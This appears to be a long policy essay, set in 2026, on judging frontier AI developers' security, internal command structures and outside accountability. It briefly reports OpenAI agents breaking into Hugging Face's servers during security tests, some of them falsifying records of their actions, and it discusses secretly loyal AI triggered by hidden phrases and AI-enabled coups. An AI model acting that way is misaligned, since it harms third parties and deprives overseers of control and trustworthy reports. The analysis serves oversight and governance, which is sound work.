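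A worse problem is that such AI could easily arrive before the security that Anthropic itself recommends for it. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that it will have such AI as soon as early 2027. Its target date for its main set of security improvements is July 1, 2027, and even then it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them.

In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on comparable physical protections.

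Other developers have promised less or been vaguer. OpenAI's framework requires extra security for its most dangerous models during development, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels but doesn't commit the company to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

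### Thefts, leaks and what anyone has checked

The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people with permission to use the models rather than from hackers.

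A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and a state that had copied a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

A smaller case from 2026 shows that people can gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, which they used outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip.

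Much of what outsiders know about security comes from the companies themselves:

| Claim | Who makes it | How far outsiders have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | People familiar with the assessments, in the Financial Times | RAND lacked internal access, according to Anthropic, and Reuters could not verify the story |
| Anthropic's safeguards do not cover the most capable attackers | Anthropic | Rosen, who has studied its practices, agrees |
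| Anthropic has built a prototype of a highly secure research environment | Anthropic | It graded its own progress |
| The contractors took no weights | Anthropic | An outsider reported the access, but this finding is the company's |

A better test is to hire skilled intruders and see whether they can reach the model's weights. RAND expects this at Security Level 3 (SL3) and above, with an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. An assessor should ask how far the team got, how long it took and what the company changed afterward.

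Keeping out a team hired to break in is limited evidence that an actor could prevent a real theft. If ten independent attempts all fail, each could still have had a 26% chance of working, because ten such attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. A state that wants the AI enough will also be more capable than the hired team. But one successful attempt shows there is a way in, so an actor that refuses to reveal its results to a confidential assessor should get little credit for having run the test.

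On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic may be secure enough for modest protective work if they guard their lists of unfixed flaws well. Neither has close to a 90% chance of keeping a decisive capability from a state that made stealing it a top priority.

### What a company cannot supply alone

A company can interview job applicants, call their references and monitor their computers, but it cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has been meeting a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, which they consider the closest a private company can get to government clearances, but they doubt this vetting is enough. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Rosen thinks AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialized government expertise. A company also cannot arrest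 a spy, and it would need the state's help to repel an armed raid.

This help reduces the actor's independence. A government that decides who gets a clearance can remove a safety researcher who objects to its plans. US clearances normally go only to citizens, so a clearance requirement could permanently exclude many of the foreign employees whom the June order barred from Mythos for 18 days. Staff under classified contracts may be unable to warn the public about what they see.

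A government that helps protect a model might also take it. RAND cautions that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. An agency that designed a company's defenses would know how to get past them. If a government controls who enters the company's building, an assessor should judge the company and the government together, because either could misuse the AI.

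Some kinds of government help take away less of a company's independence. A government can brief a company on foreign hackers, or test its defenses, without choosing its staff or holding its keys. It can also set minimum requirements and let the company decide how to meet them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies should "be required to do a lot more". RAND warns in another report that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. Those risks matter less for a decisive capability, because few small firms will have one and none should hold one without strong security.

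### Secrecy against accountability

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people are allowed to access them. Others disagreed that such a low limit was necessary or feasible. The limit would protect against theft, but it would also leave fewer people who might notice a chief executive using the AI to gain power.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the model, and that if the company's leaders abuse it, each person has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting them.

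| People with access | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone reports the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 22% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 65% |

Cutting access from 200 people to 50 makes a leak far less likely and barely reduces accountability. Cutting it again to 10 lowers the chance of a leak by another 17 percentage points, but raises the chance that nobody reports abuse from 0.5% to 35%. In practice that chance could be even higher, since leaders who wanted to abuse the AI would choose ten loyal people.

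The conflict is smaller if people can see how the actor uses a model without being able to copy it. Suppose the company with ten insiders admits two outside inspectors who can read its records of every instruction to the AI but cannot access the weights. If each inspector has a 50% chance of catching and reporting abuse, the chance that someone does so rises from 65% to 91%, with hardly any more risk of theft.

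Some security measures also help directly against abuse. A rule that two people must approve any critical use of the weights obstructs thieves, and it also obstructs a rogue executive unless the second person answers to that executive. Anthropic is building central records of all its critical AI development and will use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff and other AI systems. Anthropic's policy recommends that controls eventually apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But if the CEO's own staff run the search, they could use it to find whistleblowers, so someone independent needs access to the records and the search results.

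*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent auditors make extensive use of non-public information and examine the whole organization, including how it uses AI internally. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. An actor with a decisive capability would need continuous checks, because an abuse could start and succeed between annual audits.

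Anthropic's current policy provides for outside reviewers who see its risk reports with few or no redactions. The company also shares its full safety roadmap with every full-time employee and a redacted version with the public, so thousands of people can notice if it abandons a goal, without attackers learning the details of its defenses. It also has a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. A reliable version would let an inspector confirm, without needing a copy of either model, that a company was using the model they had examined and not a secretly altered one.

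Inspectors are insiders too, and spies will try to recruit them. They should pass the same vetting as staff, work on the premises and take no data home. If a government does the vetting, it could reject inspectors who might criticize it, so rejected candidates need a way to appeal to someone else.

None of this works as well for research ideas, because an inspector who understands a new training method leaves knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' strictest measures, including the restrictions on travel and communication, would presumably have to apply to that inspector too. Few independent experts would agree to live that way, and those who did might come to depend on the company they were inspecting.

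## Judging who inside the actor can command the AI

The people who could most easily abuse a model already have permission to use it, so security that keeps outsiders away won't stop them. An assessor therefore has to identify everyone who can, in law or in practice, tell the actor's AI what to do or stop it.

One way to do this is to imagine a specific harmful order and follow it through the organization. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants its strongest unreleased model to break into the email of the officials who regulate the company. The assessor asks:

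1. Who could give this order to a version of the model that would carry it out?
2. Who would have to cooperate?
3. Who would find out, and how soon?
4. Who could stop it, and would people obey them?

An organization chart is a poor guide to who can command or stop the AI. An engineer who maintains the model may be able to run it without its usual safeguards, and a director who can legally dismiss the chief executive may have no way to switch it off. The assessor should also repeat the exercise with other culprits, such as two engineers acting together or a government official with a contract.

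### Why abuse has needed many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders and sometimes do. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. More often, people resist by working slowly, asking for the order in writing, telling a journalist or resigning.

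AI that can do the work of soldiers, hackers or analysts removes these chances to refuse, unless someone builds refusal into the AI. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to use such systems to stage a coup, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

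A coup by an AI company looks unlikely while its lead is only a few weeks, because governments and rivals would have models nearly as good, and software alone cannot occupy a building. A fast takeoff or a large supply of autonomous weapons would make a coup much more likely. Smaller abuses, like reading a regulator's email, are possible without either, and a company that got away with several might be able to weaken the people who would otherwise stop a larger one.

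### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could do without willing helpers.

Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. A head of state could openly order military AI systems to obey the commander-in-chief without exception. Many people would consider that normal, even though the systems would then carry out illegal orders that soldiers are supposed to refuse. In a company, the same thing could happen gradually as AI takes over research and security work from employees who might have objected.

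Second, someone could give an AI a hidden loyalty during training. The AI would behave normally until it had a chance to help whoever it secretly served. The culprit could be a chief executive, a foreign spy, or a few engineers acting without their bosses' knowledge. If the company sold the model to an army, the army would be relying on a system that served someone else. If the company used the model to help train the next one, the loyalty could spread to a more capable system without anyone inserting it again.

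Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between one AI project getting far ahead of the others and a few people inside a leading project keeping its best systems to themselves. The second is easier to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their strongest models unreleased, so how many people can use them, and for what, is already a practical question.

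### Safeguards and how they fail

To prevent these abuses, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. An actor can do much of this through five measures.

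| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for what the AI will refuse | Replacing people who would refuse | Someone runs a version without the rules |
| Approval by several people | One person giving a harmful order | The leader chooses who approves |
| A log of every instruction | Using the AI in secret | Nobody independent reads the log |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secretly loyal AI | The loyalty appears too rarely for tests to find it |
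| Access for several independent groups | Exclusive access | More people could leak or misuse the capability |

Rules that require an AI to refuse certain orders are the closest substitute for the officer who refuses to storm the building. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude includes a rule against helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. An AI with such rules may also refuse a legitimate order, but that mistake is usually tolerable because people can still do the work themselves. Letting the AI take action against an owner it considered illegitimate would be much riskier.

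Publishing the rules lets outsiders argue about them, but it doesn't show that every copy of the model follows them. For research, developers keep some versions with fewer safeguards, and the contractors who used Mythos Preview without its biology filters did so from outside the company. An assessor should ask for a list of these versions, and ask who can run them and who can retrain a model to remove a refusal.

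How much protection several approvers provide depends on how independently they decide. If three approvers each have an 80% chance of rejecting a harmful order, and decide independently, all three will approve it 0.8% of the time. If all three owe their jobs to the person giving the order and tend to decide together, it could get through up to 20% of the time. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

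Auditors can miss a hidden loyalty if they only test the AI with random conversations. If a loyalty affects one conversation in a million, an auditor who tries a million random conversations has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears only after a secret phrase of ten random words, random testing is almost certain to miss it. So auditors also need to examine the training data, the record of who changed it, and the inner workings of the model. For auditors to trust that record, the people who could insert a loyalty must not be able to edit it.

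An independent group can use a model on the company's servers without holding its weights, so sharing access need not conflict with keeping the model secure. A regulator or court that could use the same model as the company would at least not be defending itself with a weaker one.

### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested the fourth question, about who could stop a leader and whether people would obey. A six-member nonprofit board controlled the company and had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, four of its members removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave the public and the staff few details.

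Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

Formal power over an AI company still has some value. In this case, the directors had not prepared the staff or investors or lined up a lasting successor, and they did not show evidence for their accusation. Staff were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving. A board with logs proving that someone had given a specific dangerous order might have had far more support.

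The directors had also struggled to find out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board that isn't told about a public launch in advance is unlikely to find out about a secret use of an internal model.

The employees' power could be a safeguard in other circumstances, since people who can force a board to reinstate a chief executive could also refuse to work for a dangerous one. But a threat to resign matters less once AI does most of the work. In a future crisis, the side that the AI and its administrators obey may win. An assessor should find out whose instructions the administrators would follow during a dispute, and whether anyone has written that down.

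### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as investors' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review published in September by staff of two advocacy groups that had criticized the restructuring, goes through each concession.

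Four of them matter most for command of the AI:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider investors' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting the release of a model.
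- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.

The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares with votes on directors. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

These powers are considerable, and the committee has used some of them. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that staff will comply when the committee wants a short delay, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it blocked a product worth billions of dollars, because nobody has said which models were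 delayed or for how long.

The people who hold these powers are less independent than the list suggests. At the time of the review, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but these members would be voting to dismiss themselves. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, but had named nobody by September. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

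A critic of this arrangement told Fortune (2026) that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", and that Altman had selected the current board. The critic did not expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, but thought people should judge a structure by imagining successors they would like less. The command test should follow this advice, and give an acceptable answer even if the assessor likes and trusts everyone currently in charge.

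Not For Private Gain rated five of the 20 concessions as met and eight more as presumably met, mostly meaning that there was no public sign of a violation. It rated three as potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The reviewers oppose the restructuring, but their ratings seem fairly restrained, and they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence.

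### What the committee could have known about Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is a better test of OpenAI's structure than an ordinary product release. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the security tests by June 27, two weeks before the company's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI restarted the tests even after the server crash in July.

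Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it supervise the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive. Its chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

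A part-time committee can decide well if someone brings it a clear question, but it can't read transcripts from thousands of agents or notice that a junior team's odd finding in May is connected to a crash in July. It needs a few full-time staff with direct access to the company's records, and a rule requiring the company to report certain events to it within hours, such as a model escaping its test environment.

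The committee may also lack power over models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its best-known power is to halt releases, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and an executive abusing AI would probably use an internal model too. The concessions gave the committee a broader right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", which might cover internal use. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right or explained how it interprets those words, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could have stopped the tests if it had known about them.

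### The reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team

Below the board, OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for judging whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it was streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

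OpenAI then denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had not asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts differ largely on whether these staff still make up a team. For the command test, two practical questions matter more than whether they are called one. The first is whether anybody compares findings across subjects, since a model that is only fairly good at hacking might be very dangerous if it is also good at improving itself. Jain could make that comparison, although Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. The second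 is whether the subject leaders could take a warning to the Safety and Security Committee if Jain or Altman disagreed with it. If they can't, one or two executives can decide what the committee hears.

The reorganization looks badly timed because it came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. It could still be an improvement if it made clear who is responsible for each danger. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing who makes the final judgment on each model and who can appeal it.

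### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single special share that lets it choose a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees who should have no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones.

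*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains the trust's original legal design. Unusually, the trust exists to serve a purpose rather than particular people. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed and the company raised money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice is valuable because it gives the trust a chance to act through its directors before the decision takes effect.

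*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market filing denies the company's trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a harmful order, the trustees would first have to hear about it and then persuade their directors to act, or replace them.

The trust has not always held the board majority it is entitled to. In early October 2026 it could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As loops notes, the chief executive can break a tie, so for at least four months Amodei and the other two could have outvoted the trust's directors. Nothing suggests that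 they did so, but the trust was not guarding its majority very carefully when it left the seat empty for so long.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in late October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees may well recognize an attempt to grab power, but they would need technical advisers who do not work for Anthropic to recognize that a model is slipping out of control.

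### Who can overrule the trust

People have long suspected that the trust is weaker than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter letting other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

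The stock market listing made the picture clearer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out who votes on what:

| Holder | What it controls |
|---|---|
| The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one shared company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of votes on general matters |
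| Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Some way to overrule the trust is reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise remove a hostile group that captured it. Requiring employees' consent also seems safer than leaving the decision to investors. But the employees hold shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that supervised him. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, the founders might get the votes they needed just when the trust was trying to restrain them.

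The founders' power depends on most of them agreeing how to vote. If they cannot, Lichtenberg reports, their share follows the public shareholders' votes. While all seven are still involved, four make a majority. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. If only three were left, two of them could apparently direct more than half of the general votes.

Seven people who must agree are a better check than one person. But these seven have worked together for years and two are siblings, so an assessor shouldn't count them as seven independent judges.

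### What the listing changed

According to Anthropic (2026), the company completed its listing on November 20, 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, although a sale of that size would give outside investors real influence in most companies.

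So the listing gave investors very little formal command over the AI. It strengthened the founders, who are now guaranteed a majority of the general votes even if they sell or give away nearly all their shares. This protects the company from investors who want it to cut spending on safety, but it also protects the founders from investors who notice them behaving badly.

Money can still influence people who have the votes. Each founder held roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens the incentive but leaves them billions. Thousands of employees can also now see how delaying a model affects the share price. The trustees are meant to be free of this pressure, so it matters a lot whether they can act without the employees' help.

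KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, describes three other arrangements. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules don't require Anthropic's committee for choosing directors to be fully independent, and Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on it. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Having one is a good sign, but like OpenAI's committee it will depend heavily on who briefs it. Once the founders' special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover, and perhaps the removal of bad directors.

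### A company controlled by its founder

A company with one controlling founder has a simpler chain of command. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. He might listen to the board, and he could resist investors who wanted a reckless release. But if he gave the harmful order, nobody inside the company could lawfully overrule him for long. The assessor would have to rely on employees or the AI refusing, or on the state intervening.

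OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger formal safeguards than this, since each has a body that could replace the chief executive's allies on the board. How much those safeguards help depends on whether that body finds out in time and whether anyone obeys it.

### Whether the right to intervene would work

An oversight body can stop an abuse only if someone warns it, the warning arrives early enough, its members agree to act, and staff carry out the decision. If each step has an 80% chance of going well, the body succeeds only 41% of the time. Adding legal powers doesn't improve the first two steps, which were probably the weakest at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI's board did act, but the staff refused to accept its decision.

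A quick response matters more with AI than with most corporate wrongdoing. A board that discovers an accounting fraud after six months can still recover some of the money. An AI could copy a government's files or plant itself in thousands of computers over a weekend, before the directors could meet. The body therefore needs someone on duty who can suspend a model immediately and debate the decision afterwards. That person should have the power to stop the AI but not to give it new tasks, so that a mistake or a bribe would do less harm.

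An assessor can test some of this with a drill. Without warning the chief executive, the oversight body orders staff to suspend an unreleased model. The assessor measures how long every copy takes to stop, and notes whether the administrators act on the order or first ask the chief executive for permission. The assessor could also plant a fake record of a harmful instruction in the logs to see whether anyone reports it, to whom, and after how many days.

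A drill can't reproduce the pressure of November 2023, when employees stood to lose a lot of money. Staff who obey when nothing is at stake might still side with a popular chief executive in a real dispute. But a drill can still reveal delays, because an order that takes three days to reach the right administrator in a drill is unlikely to arrive faster when an executive is trying to block it.

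## Judging who outside the actor can stop or punish it

A board can lose a fight with its chief executive, so an assessor also needs to know who outside the actor could intervene. Accountability consists of three powers that outsiders may hold, and there is a question to ask about each:

- **The power to learn.** Who has a right to find out what the actor is doing with its strongest AI, and how soon?
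- **The power to stop.** Who can make the actor halt a training run or switch off a model, including one it has never released?
- **The power to punish.** Who can impose a penalty large enough to matter, and could they still impose it after the actor had misused its AI?

The power to reveal a dangerous experiment and the power to stop it may belong to different bodies. A newspaper can reveal the experiment but can't halt it, and a regulator with every legal power can't act if nobody tells it about the experiment.

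### Why punishment comes too late

A fine makes an abuse unprofitable for a company only if pF > B, where B is the company's gain, F is the fine and p is the chance that someone catches the company and makes it pay. Suppose an abuse is worth $1 billion, the fine is $1.5 billion and p is 80%. The expected fine is $1.2 billion, which is more than the company would gain. But if the company's AI can hide the evidence or intimidate the regulator, p might fall to 8% and the expected fine to $120 million. The fine would then have to exceed $12.5 billion to deter the company. For an actor with a decisive capability, p could be close to zero, and no fine would be large enough.

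Punishment is even less use against a catastrophic accident, because there may be nobody left to impose it.

Outsiders need the power to stop an actor before it gets a decisive capability, and they should be able to use that power without the actor's cooperation. The US government's June order worked because Anthropic obeyed and switched its models off. An assessor should ask what the authorities could do if a company refused. For example, would cloud providers and electricity suppliers cut it off, and has anyone arranged this with them? A company that owns its data centers and generators would be harder to stop than one that rents them.

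### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, come closest to giving outsiders these powers. The terms of SB 53 described below come from the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and those of the RAISE Act come from a law firm's summary, Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet give anyone any power.

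| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Much the same, plus a filing that names the owners | Assess and reduce serious risks; document models for regulators |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
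| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Models used only internally | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Risk summaries to the regulator, normally every three months | Mostly exempt |
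| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

Under SB 53, each company writes the framework that the state holds it to. It can weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to break its promises but does little to ensure that the promises are good.

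The reporting duty is also narrower than it appears. An incident counts as critical if it causes death or injury through stolen weights or loss of control, or if it causes a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, but on a small scale and during a test, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. California may never learn that an AI broke into a stranger's servers if the AI neither deceived its developer nor caused a catastrophe.

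SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones. A company must send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see them. The summaries are normally due every three months, which would be far too slow in a fast takeoff. California also lets a company propose a different schedule, whereas in New York the regulator would have to agree to it.

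The state fines are small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's. New York will charge a company that fails to file its ownership statement $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

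The EU has the strongest formal powers, but they apply only to models on the European market. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Act requires disclosure to regulators rather than the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The duty to report incidents is also uncertain, because the Act defines a serious incident in terms suited to finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that courts should follow the law's purpose rather than this wording. That seems sensible, but a company facing a fine would argue for the literal wording.

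### Who can safely report a danger

Regulators often have to rely on employees to tell them what a company has left out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It also protects those who warn about internal models. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for an injunction and legal fees.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains servers might be the first to notice an executive secretly using a model, but may not qualify. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. New York's law has no whistleblower protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and applies to breaches of the AI Act, but a warning about something the Act permits might not count as a report of a breach.

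An assessor should find out which people with access to the actor's strongest model could lawfully report abuse without losing their jobs. If only a safety team of thirty could, an executive can avoid them by giving the work to someone else.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies with frontier models should set up:

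1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

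This design is reasonable for a company that wants to behave well. If OpenAI had had a working version in May, the sighting of its agents' message board might have been reported to someone who understood it. But the reports ultimately go to the company's own directors, and the accord gives no outsider the power to stop or punish anyone. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

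The signatories could give the accord some legal force without waiting for Congress. If a large developer wrote the four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for not following them. An assessor can check whether any signatory has done this, which would be better evidence of commitment than signing the accord.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants laws that go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed five principles for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out their content:

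1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
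4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training and internal use is the most important of these for an assessor, since no US law in the table has anything like it. It also goes beyond what Amodei proposed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he compared AI models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse their release. A company could obey such a rule and still build a decisive capability that it never released.

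Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The process would have to specify what happens when the regulator runs out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which government evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then let models through without finishing its evaluations. If release had to wait for the evaluation instead, the developer would have a reason to help the evaluators finish. The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the testing itself rather than rely on a new industry of private assessors.

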